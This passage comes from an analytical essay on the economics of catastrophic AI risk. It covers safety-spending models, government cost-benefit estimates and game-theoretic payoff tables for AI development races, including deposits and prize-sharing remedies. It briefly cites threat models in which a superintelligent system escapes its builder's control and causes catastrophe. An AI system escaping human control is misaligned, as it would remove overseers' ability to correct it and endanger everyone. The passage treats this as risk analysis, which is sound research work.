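"Selfish" here means that people alive today give no weight to future generations, not that each person or company acts alone. Jones models a representative person, who cannot free-ride, so he estimates the best level of safety for a whole country rather than the level its companies would choose. He does say that AI companies' decisions have huge effects on others and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

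One standard remedy is a fine. Varian shows that when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the cheapest provider of safety will choose the best level if it must pay for everyone else's losses after a failure. Nobody could collect a fine after an extinction, so a government would have to charge companies beforehand, perhaps through the tax on AI chips that Jones suggests considering.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that even a small risk of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. In some of their scenarios, a planner acting for humanity would rather not develop advanced AI at all. If they instead assume that extra wealth can add to well-being without limit, the planner may accept the risk but would still pay a great deal to reduce it.

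Growiec and Prettner (2025) also describe an opposing effect in *The Paradox of Doom*. They argue that people who expect extinction become more impatient, since they may not live to enjoy what they save. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, so his expected remaining life is about 100 years. An additional 1% annual risk of extinction cuts that to about 50 years and halves the value of surviving any particular danger. In the spending model, halving *L* reduces voluntary spending by $69 billion.

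The paradox is strongest for risks that spending cannot remove. In the model, raising *p*₀ alone increases spending because there is more danger to prevent. Growiec and Prettner make a similar exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk of extinction. Impatience should therefore discourage safety spending mainly when people expect something else to kill them or doubt that the measures will work.

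### Would one country pay?

A national government might have enough at stake to pay for a lot of safety on its own. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, test this with the cost-benefit method that American agencies use for ordinary regulations. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. Up to $10 billion of this would go to AI safety and governance.

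They assume that the measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
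4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even without counting anyone outside the United States. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

The estimated reduction in risk is the weak point, because it is a judgement rather than a measurement. It is also far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, in which $400 billion would reduce the risk by only about 0.005 points. But the AI measures would be worth their cost even if they reduced the risk by much less than 0.1 points. At the same values, $10 billion is worth spending if it has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

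Shulman and Thornley also consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone, because Americans would gain only $646 billion, but it could be worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. Free-riding between states matters most for measures like this, whose benefits exceed their cost for the world as a whole but not for any one country.

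The public-good problem can't explain why a government neglects measures whose domestic benefits alone exceed their cost. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, citing an estimate of $10–50 million for 2020. Even if spending has grown a hundredfold from $100 million, it is only a tenth of the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify. If they are right about the benefits, governments have been spending less than national self-interest alone would justify.

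They suggest this is partly because people find it hard to appreciate the danger, politicians gain little by preventing something voters rarely think about, and citizens can free-ride on the few in their country who campaign for a safer world. A treaty between governments would not solve these problems unless it also changed what governments want.

### People who cannot pay

Extinction would also deprive future generations of their lives. They can't fund research, vote or sign a treaty, so their losses don't affect voluntary spending unless people alive today care about them. Governments can borrow and leave later taxpayers to repay the debt, but today's voters still have to agree to the spending, and people born thousands of years from now are unlikely to help repay it.

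Suppose future people would lose *F* in total, on top of the *NL* that present actors would lose. The best level of spending is then *k* ln(*p*₀(*NL* + *F*)/*k*). In the four-actor example, present actors would lose $200 trillion in total, and voluntary spending leaves a risk of 0.2%.

| Future people's loss | Best spending | Best level of risk | Voluntary risk is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not counted** | $530 billion | 0.05% | 4 times |
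| **Equal to the present loss** | $599 billion | 0.025% | 8 times |
| **Nine times the present loss** | $760 billion | 0.005% | 40 times |

An agreement among the four actors would close only the part of the gap that affects them. Raising spending from $530 billion to $760 billion would cost them $230 billion and benefit them by about $90 billion, so they would refuse if they cared only about themselves. If future people's losses are nine times as large as theirs, the same increase is worth about $900 billion in total.

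Jones also finds that the best level of spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5% when he includes one future generation the size of the present population. The problem with units affects both figures, but counting more people would still raise the best level of spending whenever some spending was worthwhile.

Shulman and Thornley nevertheless argue that a government acting only on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put overwhelming weight on the future. The government using cost-benefit analysis would already fund the most effective measures, leaving less risk for further measures to remove. In their example, engineered diseases pose a 1% risk and two measures would each halve whatever risk remains, so the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25.

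The table supports their point about percentages, since the last $230 billion reduces the risk by just 0.045 percentage points. Whether that is "almost as much" depends on the value of that reduction, which is small for the present actors but could be very large for future generations.

Shulman and Thornley propose that governments count what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future people, without imposing costs that citizens would reject. They have in mind especially refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects, which they think would build extensive refuges. Over a decade, that is about $17 billion, a small part of the extra $230 billion in the example.

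## Building the payoff table for a shared risk

The spending model leaves out restraint, in which an actor holds off on building a system it badly wants while a rival decides whether to do the same. As in the valley, a harm nobody can escape doesn't necessarily create a dilemma. Whether an AI catastrophe creates one depends on how large the risk is, whether a second project adds to it, and what each actor loses if its rival succeeds.

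### A game with one number

In November 2026, Conitzer analysed the decision to start *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs a better one, and so on. At an AI safety event the month before, people had disagreed about whether this decision is a prisoner's dilemma.

In his game, each of two actors can go ahead with a project or hold back. Going ahead brings an actor a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to each of them. Neither actor benefits from the other's project. If the risks add up, two projects do twice the expected damage of one.

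| | Second holds back | Second goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 0, 0 | −*r*, 1 − *r* |
| **First goes ahead** | 1 − *r*, −*r* | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* |

The actors are in identical positions, so one actor's payoffs are enough to compare different levels of risk. Conitzer uses these three.

| | Neither goes ahead | Only this actor does | Only the other does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
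| ***r* = 1/4** | 0 | 0.25 less than 1, or 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| ***r* = 3/4** | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| ***r* = 3/2** | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

At 1/4, going ahead is dominant, and both actors end up better off than if neither had. At 3/4, going ahead is still dominant, but both end up worse off, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 3/2, going ahead does the actor more harm than good, so restraint is dominant.

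The payoffs are the same as in the valley, with a saving of 1 and smoke that does *r* of harm to each household, so here too the dilemma exists only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1.

Suppose going ahead is worth $1 trillion to a state, and a catastrophe would cost it $50 trillion, as in the spending example. Then *r* is 50 times the probability that one project causes a catastrophe, and the dilemma exists only if that probability is between about 1% and 2%. Above 2%, a state that cared only about itself would stop without a treaty. A company that counts only its shareholders' money might gain $100 billion and lose at most its own value, say $1 trillion. It would face the dilemma only if the probability were between about 5% and 10%.

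Anyone who thinks that the risk is 20% and that the actors are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore has to explain how both can be true. The actors may expect to gain far more than these figures suggest, or they may not believe the risk is that high.

### When a second project adds no risk

Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which either every such project would end humanity or none would, and nobody knows which. Two projects are then no more dangerous than one, and each actor gets 1 − *r* if both go ahead. He gives the payoffs for 3/2, and the others follow from the same formula.

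| | Neither goes ahead | Only this actor does | Only the other does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***r* = 1/4** | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| ***r* = 3/4** | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| ***r* = 3/2** | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

When *r* is below 1, going ahead is the dominant strategy and leaves both actors better off. When *r* is above 1, the game is an assurance game. If an actor expects the other to hold back, it holds back too, because 0 is better than −0.5. If it expects the other to go ahead, it goes ahead too, because −0.5 is better than −1.5. The game is not a prisoner's dilemma at any value of *r*.

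Conitzer illustrates this with two people who rent separate flats in the same house. Both like candles, but the builders may have used extremely flammable materials, in which case one lit candle would destroy the house and everything the tenants own. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if one tenant is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well do so too, since it adds nothing to the danger.

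He finds it odd that sensible people would end up in this equilibrium, since not lighting candles seems like the default. His best explanation is habit. Perhaps the tenants always used tiny candles that gave off little heat, and one day the shops sold only large ones. AI developers may similarly expect each other to keep building because everyone did so when the systems were weaker.

Conitzer assumes that the tenants themselves would escape the fire. Otherwise they would have a third option, moving out, which nobody would have in a catastrophe that spared no one.

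### Risks that partly overlap

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. Let the overlap *o* run from 0, where the risks add up, to 1, where a second project adds no further risk. Two projects then do (2 − *o*)*r* of damage to each actor.

If the other actor holds back, going ahead still gains an actor 1 − *r*. If the other goes ahead, joining in adds damage of only (1 − *o*)*r*, so it gains 1 − (1 − *o*)*r*. If both go ahead, each ends up with 1 − (2 − *o*)*r*. Setting these three expressions to zero gives the boundaries:

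- Below 1/(2 − *o*), going ahead is dominant and good for both.
- Between 1/(2 − *o*) and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 1 and 1/(1 − *o*), it is an assurance game.
- Above 1/(1 − *o*), restraint is dominant.

| Overlap | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.5 to 1 | Never | Above 1 |
| **0.5** | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Above 2 |
| **0.9** | 0.91 to 1 | 1 to 10 | Above 10 |
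| **1** | Never | Above 1 | Never |

The overlap depends on why systems fail. If each project has an independent probability *p* of causing the same catastrophe, the probability that at least one does so is 2*p* − *p*², or (2 − *p*)*p*, so the overlap is *p*, which is close to 0 for small risks. If every developer relies on the same method and that method has a fatal flaw, the overlap is close to 1. Similar methods therefore make a prisoner's dilemma less likely and an assurance game more likely.

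The type of game affects what a treaty has to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor wants to break the treaty even when the others comply, so the treaty must change the payoffs with penalties or rewards. In an assurance game, it may be enough to let each actor see that the others are holding back.

With *N* actors and risks that add up, the condition from the valley puts the dilemma between 1/*N* and 1. For ten states with the stakes above, the dilemma would arise at probabilities of about 0.2% to 2% per project, so smaller risks can create it when there are more actors.

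However, adding more actors does not raise the upper boundary. Dasdan credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the insight that the temptation to defect grows with the number of actors if each bears only its share of a fixed total harm. But in a catastrophe that spares nobody, each actor bears its own loss in full, no matter how many others there are.

Risks can't keep adding up, since a probability can't exceed 100%. If 50 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first 49 would together create a risk of about 92%, and the last would add only 0.4 percentage points. That last developer might go ahead because a catastrophe was probably coming anyway, even though it would have held back if the others had.

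### What the winner takes from the loser

Conitzer's game has no winner, because both projects can succeed side by side. He notes that a rival's project could be good or bad for an actor, but sets its value at 0 because his argument doesn't depend on it. The boundaries do depend on it. Suppose the rival's project is worth *b*, which is negative if the rival's success leaves the actor weaker. An actor's own choice can't change *b*, so its reasons for going ahead stay the same. But if both go ahead, each now gets 1 + *b* − (2 − *o*)*r*, and for negative *b* the dilemma runs from

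(1 + *b*)/(2 − *o*) to 1.

If *b* is −1, each actor's gain cancels out the other's, and every risk between 0 and 1 creates a dilemma, even if the overlap is complete. The temptation then comes from rivalry, and the shared risk makes giving in to it more harmful.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) combined rivalry with shared risk in an early version of this argument. An actor loses 1 by building, and an actor that builds alone takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe, in which case both lose 10 and nothing is transferred. When that chance is 50%, an actor gets −1 on average by building alone, −6 if both build, −10 if only the other builds and 0 if neither does. It therefore does best by matching the other's choice. If the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint is dominant only above 90%.

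*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a simple rule for the first boundary. Suppose the catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, and only the winner's system can cause it. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the probability of catastrophe reaches 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% if *k* is 1, 10% if *k* is 9 and 1% if *k* is 99.

This boundary depends only on whether an actor would race against a rival that was holding back, not on how bad it would be to lose. Fear of losing therefore can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, though it does make each side want more confidence that the other will hold back before it does so itself. In a comment, the post's author adds that restraint can become the only equilibrium if a loser's system could also cause the catastrophe, which would make the overlap described above incomplete.

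*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) explicitly models the winner's advantage. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country will develop human-level AI first and get a payoff of *A*, and the other will get *B*. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*.

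Accelerating alone improves a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and an assurance game when *c* is larger. For example, suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that doesn't accelerate against one that does has a 30% chance of winning. Extra speed is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16.

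| | Neither accelerates | Only this country does | Only the other does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 10** | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| ***c* = 20** | 60 | 56 | 24 | 40 |

At a cost of 10, a country prefers 66 to 60 and accelerates even if its rival does not. At 20, it prefers 60 to 56 and stays at the baseline if it trusts its rival to do the same. Reducing the winner's advantage has a similar effect. If being second were worth 70, extra speed would be worth only 6, and a cost of 10 would be enough to remove the dilemma.

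This is Conitzer's game with complete overlap and *b* = −1, if one measures the cost in units of what extra speed is worth. Complete overlap implausibly implies that a country would still accelerate if its rival did, even if *c* were 1,000, because a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this as an assumption that others could change. If the second country added half as much danger as the first, restraint would be dominant in the example for any *c* above 32.

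They also let countries earn returns while they wait for human-level AI to arrive. Suppose it has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and each country keeps to one policy throughout. With a cost of 20, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if a country that accelerates alone earns at most 0.44 more per round than it would under mutual restraint. A modest commercial reward for speed could therefore cancel the deterrent effect of a much larger but more distant danger.

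### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume the greatest possible winner's advantage. Like many advocates of racing, they suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous:

- Rivals that expected to be at the winner's mercy might attack its data centres before it finished.
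- A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its builder if it escaped control.
- The few people who controlled the system could overthrow their own government.

They conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. The first two dangers support that conclusion well, because they threaten the winning state as a whole. The third is a weaker reason for restraint, since the leaders who decide whether to race may expect to be in control themselves.

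Katzke and Futerman also explain why a frightened state might race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers domination by China as bad as losing control, it will go ahead, because building is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse that decision.

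They argue that verification needn't be perfect, because the more both states gain from mutual restraint compared with a race, the less confident each needs to be that its rival will hold back. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

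The example from Abraham and colleagues is also an assurance game when the cost is 20, but there a country needs to be at least 80% confident that the other will hold back. In general, with complete overlap, the confidence it needs is 1/*r*, which is 80% when the damage is 1.25 times the gain from going ahead and 10% when it is ten times the gain. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about imperfect verification is therefore justified if the damage far exceeds the private gain, but not if the two are close.

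### When one state is ahead

The models so far assume equal competitors. Roussel and colleagues let one state lead. Each of two states chooses to race or pause, and four variables determine the payoffs:

- The *capability gap* (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The *winner's advantage* (*W*) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
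- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* (*C*) is a multiple of the value of winning safely.
- *Technological uncertainty* (*σ*) makes the outcome of the race harder to predict.

A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and one that wins after pausing never does. Once one state has won, the loser's choice does not affect the risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% gave such disasters at least a 10% chance, and respondents to an earlier survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The 15% is not calculated from these figures, so it is best treated as a judgement.

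The model produces four "strategic worlds".

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause |
| **Trust** | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| **Subversion** | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
| **Preemption** | Both race |

For states with equal capabilities, their formulas give the following boundaries.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
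|---|---|---|---|
| ***W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1** | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| ***W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2** | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| ***W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1** | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Even when the winner takes everything, two equal states would therefore pause without needing to trust each other if a catastrophe were more than about nine times as bad as winning is good. Extinction might well be that bad. Pausing can be each state's best choice whatever the other does, because the risks they create only partly overlap and a second racing state still adds some. With the values in the first row, one racing state creates a 12.3% risk of catastrophe, and a second raises it to 15%.

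A lead changes the result. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If *C* is 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it still has a 62% chance of winning if it pauses and the laggard races. The laggard races because it has little chance of winning otherwise. A treaty would then have to change only the laggard's choice, and assurances from the frontrunner would not be enough to do that.

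These results depend on the model's definition of a pause. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins safely. That is closer to careful development than to a moratorium in which nobody gets superintelligence. Because somebody always wins, *σ* also doesn't cover the case where superintelligence is impossible. A higher *σ* mainly reduces how much a state gains by cutting corners.

The 15% risk affects speed as well as danger, because safety slows progress in the model. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, it would also give less of a speed advantage. In the first row, Trust would then begin at 2.9 instead of 1.6, but Safe Harmony would begin at 5.2 instead of 8.9.

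Greater danger also favours restraint in models where actors move repeatedly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep adjusting their speed. They find that a low risk of disaster supports only racing, an intermediate risk supports either racing or restraint, and a high risk supports only restraint. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate as development continues and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

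### Errors to look for in a payoff table

1. **Numbers in the wrong cells.** By convention, the row player's payoff comes first. Read that way, the table that Katzke and Futerman print gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the one that races. Restraint would then be dominant, which contradicts their text. Swapping the two numbers fixes the table.

2. **Ties that look like a change of game.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Restraint by both also pays 3, so they conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But racing still does just as well against a rival that holds back, and better against one that races (1 instead of 0). The payoff has to fall slightly further before a state has a positive reason to hold back.

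3. **Calculations with numbers that show only an order.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on their figures beyond the ranking. A ranking is enough to identify the type of game, but not to work out how much confidence a state needs in its rival.

4. **Payoffs inferred from behaviour.** Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, companies may be racing because they have misjudged what is good for them. Their behaviour shows what they believe at most.

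5. **One round in place of the whole game.** In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 each per round, while two who both choose the safe one get 1. Judged by a single round, there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, the safe pair gets 59 each, and the unsafe pair gets 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding ruin. Once the risk of ruin exceeds about 13%, both players would do better if both were safe.

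6. **The world's loss in place of the actor's own.** Someone who enters the harm to all of humanity as *r* will find that restraint is dominant almost everywhere, but a self-interested actor weighs only its own loss.

7. **One estimate of the risk for everybody.** Suppose risks add up, and one actor believes that *r* is 1/4 while the other believes it is 3/2. The first goes ahead and the second holds back, whatever each expects of the other. Neither is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game by its own estimate, and better verification would not help.

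## Allowing for a race that is already under way

The payoff tables treat racing as a single choice. Developers in a real race decide repeatedly how much care to take, how fast to go and when to deploy, often with rivals close behind. Economists have modelled these decisions in several ways, and two models from 2026 seem to give opposite results on whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe would make developers more careful.

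### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

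A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's system works. The "enmity" *e* is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same level of safety. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, so the team gains *εes*/*µ*. But it might have won anyway, and its system would then be more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

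*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 40%, and the risk is 60%. Halving the enmity would cut the risk to 20%, and having two teams instead of five would eliminate it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks when *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2.

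| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks when the second team is close behind, but takes every precaution when its lead is at least *e*. Still, when enmity and *µ* are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

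In this model, a worse disaster does make teams more careful. Because the model fixes the value of success at 1 and disaster at 0, the size of the disaster affects the result only through *e*. Suppose winning is worth 10, a rival's success is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −10. Compared with winning, losing to a rival is then half as bad as a disaster, so *e* is 0.5. If a disaster were worth −90, *e* would be 0.1, and the five teams would take no risks. The disaster deters them because each team's own precautions determine how dangerous its system is.

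### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. The first system then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect building human-level AI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each expects to gain by building it. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

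The critical number also matters for policies that limit computing power. More resources per firm always speed up development. But when there are few firms, extra resources can also make the system safer, because firms spend part of them on safety. Limiting resources in a concentrated industry could therefore make the system less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that mergers, or a cautious public project, can help in some circumstances.

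*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how strong the effect of competition might be. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and a catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake. The table covers the "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field.

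| | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two laboratories racing** | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **Three racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five racing** | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| **A common rule for three** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing laboratories is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the model reproduced a 50% research share. The other rows depend on those inputs, so they show how much competition could matter rather than how dangerous AI is.

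Gan calls the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". Three laboratories acting together would delay another month if that reduced the hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory racing against the other two would require a reduction of 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 points come from its impatience for profits and 0.5 from ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. The remaining 7.5 points, which account for most of the pressure to race in this example, come from its fear of losing the market to a rival.

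The two papers also differ on whether one firm can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one laboratory makes its rivals slow down only if the winner's prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory would keep anyway, where *N* is the number of laboratories. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. The condition always holds for two laboratories, but for five the prize has to be more than 15 times that amount.

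### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the end of the race, when two actors can each deploy human-level AI. The actor that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The system costs *I* to deploy and is worth *V* if it works. It is safe with probability *π*, and if it isn't, both actors lose *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the prize, and Tan expects *S* to be close to zero.

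- The leader gets (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- The follower gets *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

An actor is indifferent between leading and following when these are equal. Both include the expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, so we can remove it from both sides. This leaves (1 − 2*S*)*πV* = *I*, and leading is better whenever

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

The size of the catastrophe, *D*, cancels out of the comparison between leading and following because following offers no protection from a catastrophe. The choice between the two therefore doesn't depend on *D*. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

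*D* does affect whether deployment is worthwhile. The leader expects to gain only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). The two actors together expect to gain only if *V* is above (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *D* is doubled because a catastrophe harms them both. The table gives the three thresholds when *I* is 1, *π* is 50% and the winner takes everything.

| Loss from catastrophe | Leading beats following | The leader breaks even | Both together break even |
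|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **20** | 2 | 22 | 42 |
| **100** | 2 | 102 | 202 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose *D* is 20 and *V* is 10. Deploying gives an actor 5 − 10 − 1 = −6 on average, but following gives it −10, so it deploys even though it expects a loss. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the second threshold without changing the first.

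Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will go ahead. Otherwise, one could object that an actor in this position should compare −6 with 0, which is what it would get if nobody deployed. A standard argument from the economics of preemption supports Tan's assumption. Suppose *V* is rising steadily and both actors plan to deploy when it reaches 22, where the leader breaks even. Each has an even chance of being first, so each expects the average of 0 and −10, or −5. An actor that deployed at 21 would get −0.5, so each would rather go early. But if both plan to deploy at 21, each would rather go at 20, and so on down to 2, where both get −10.

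This reasoning depends on the actors expecting someone to deploy eventually. If both knew that *V* would never reach 22 and that *π* would never improve, neither would ever profit by deploying, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. With a *D* of 100, *V* would have to reach 102 for deployment to be profitable. The size of the catastrophe can therefore still matter, because it affects whether the actors expect eventual deployment.

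The cancellation also depends on both systems being equally safe. If an actor thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, leading is worth an extra *D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>) to it, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". When *D* is 20, an actor that gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival 40% has a premium of 2. Since this is more than the cost of deploying, it would deploy even a worthless system to stop its rival from going first. In this case, a worse catastrophe speeds up the race. An actor with the opposite beliefs has a negative premium. It would wait until *V* reached 7.5, and a worse catastrophe would make it wait longer. However, few developers are likely to believe that their rivals are more careful.

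Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not by itself stop the race, because it would change the actors' estimates of *D* but not the advantage of being first. But it might also change their estimates of *π*. If they came to believe that a system had only a 10% chance of being safe, the first threshold would rise from 2 to 10, because winning the race would be less likely to bring the prize.

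### Making the deployer pay or the winner share

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to make the leader pay an additional penalty if its system is unsafe. The follower doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel out. When the winner takes everything, a penalty *P* raises the first threshold to

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*)/*π*.

A penalty of 2*D* makes this equal to the threshold at which both actors together break even. The leader bears its own loss of *D*, but so does the follower, so *D* cancels and the penalty has to replace both losses. In the example, a penalty of 20 moves deployment from 2 to 22, and one of 40 moves it to 42.

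This closes the region only in the sense that nobody deploys before the two actors together would break even. At 42, the leader still expects to lose 10, including the penalty, and the follower also expects to lose 10. The regulator expects to collect 20, so the three together break even.

Nobody could collect a fine after an extinction, so Tan wants the leader to deposit the money beforehand. The leader would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The deposit could be smaller than in the formula, where the leader pays only if the system is unsafe, because losing 20 for certain has the same effect as a 50% chance of losing 40. Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but points out that smaller deposits would still delay deployment. They would work best for disasters that are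 severe but survivable.

The other remedy is to share the prize. Tan finds that the region closes when the follower's share reaches

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*).

With a *D* of 20, this is 10/21, or about 48%. Deployment then happens at 42, and the leader and the follower both have an expected payoff of exactly 0. Prize-sharing therefore does more than the penalty, since nobody deploys at an expected loss.

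Smaller shares have much less effect. A share of 40% moves deployment only from 2 to 10, well short of the 22 at which the leader would originally have broken even. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the share has to be to half. Tan suggests a *windfall clause*, an advance commitment to redistribute the profits from advanced AI. Military dominance, Tan's main reason for expecting the follower to get nothing, would be harder to divide than money.

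### When danger makes rivals slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A *safety threshold*, which stands for progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If that distance is *x*, the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) is

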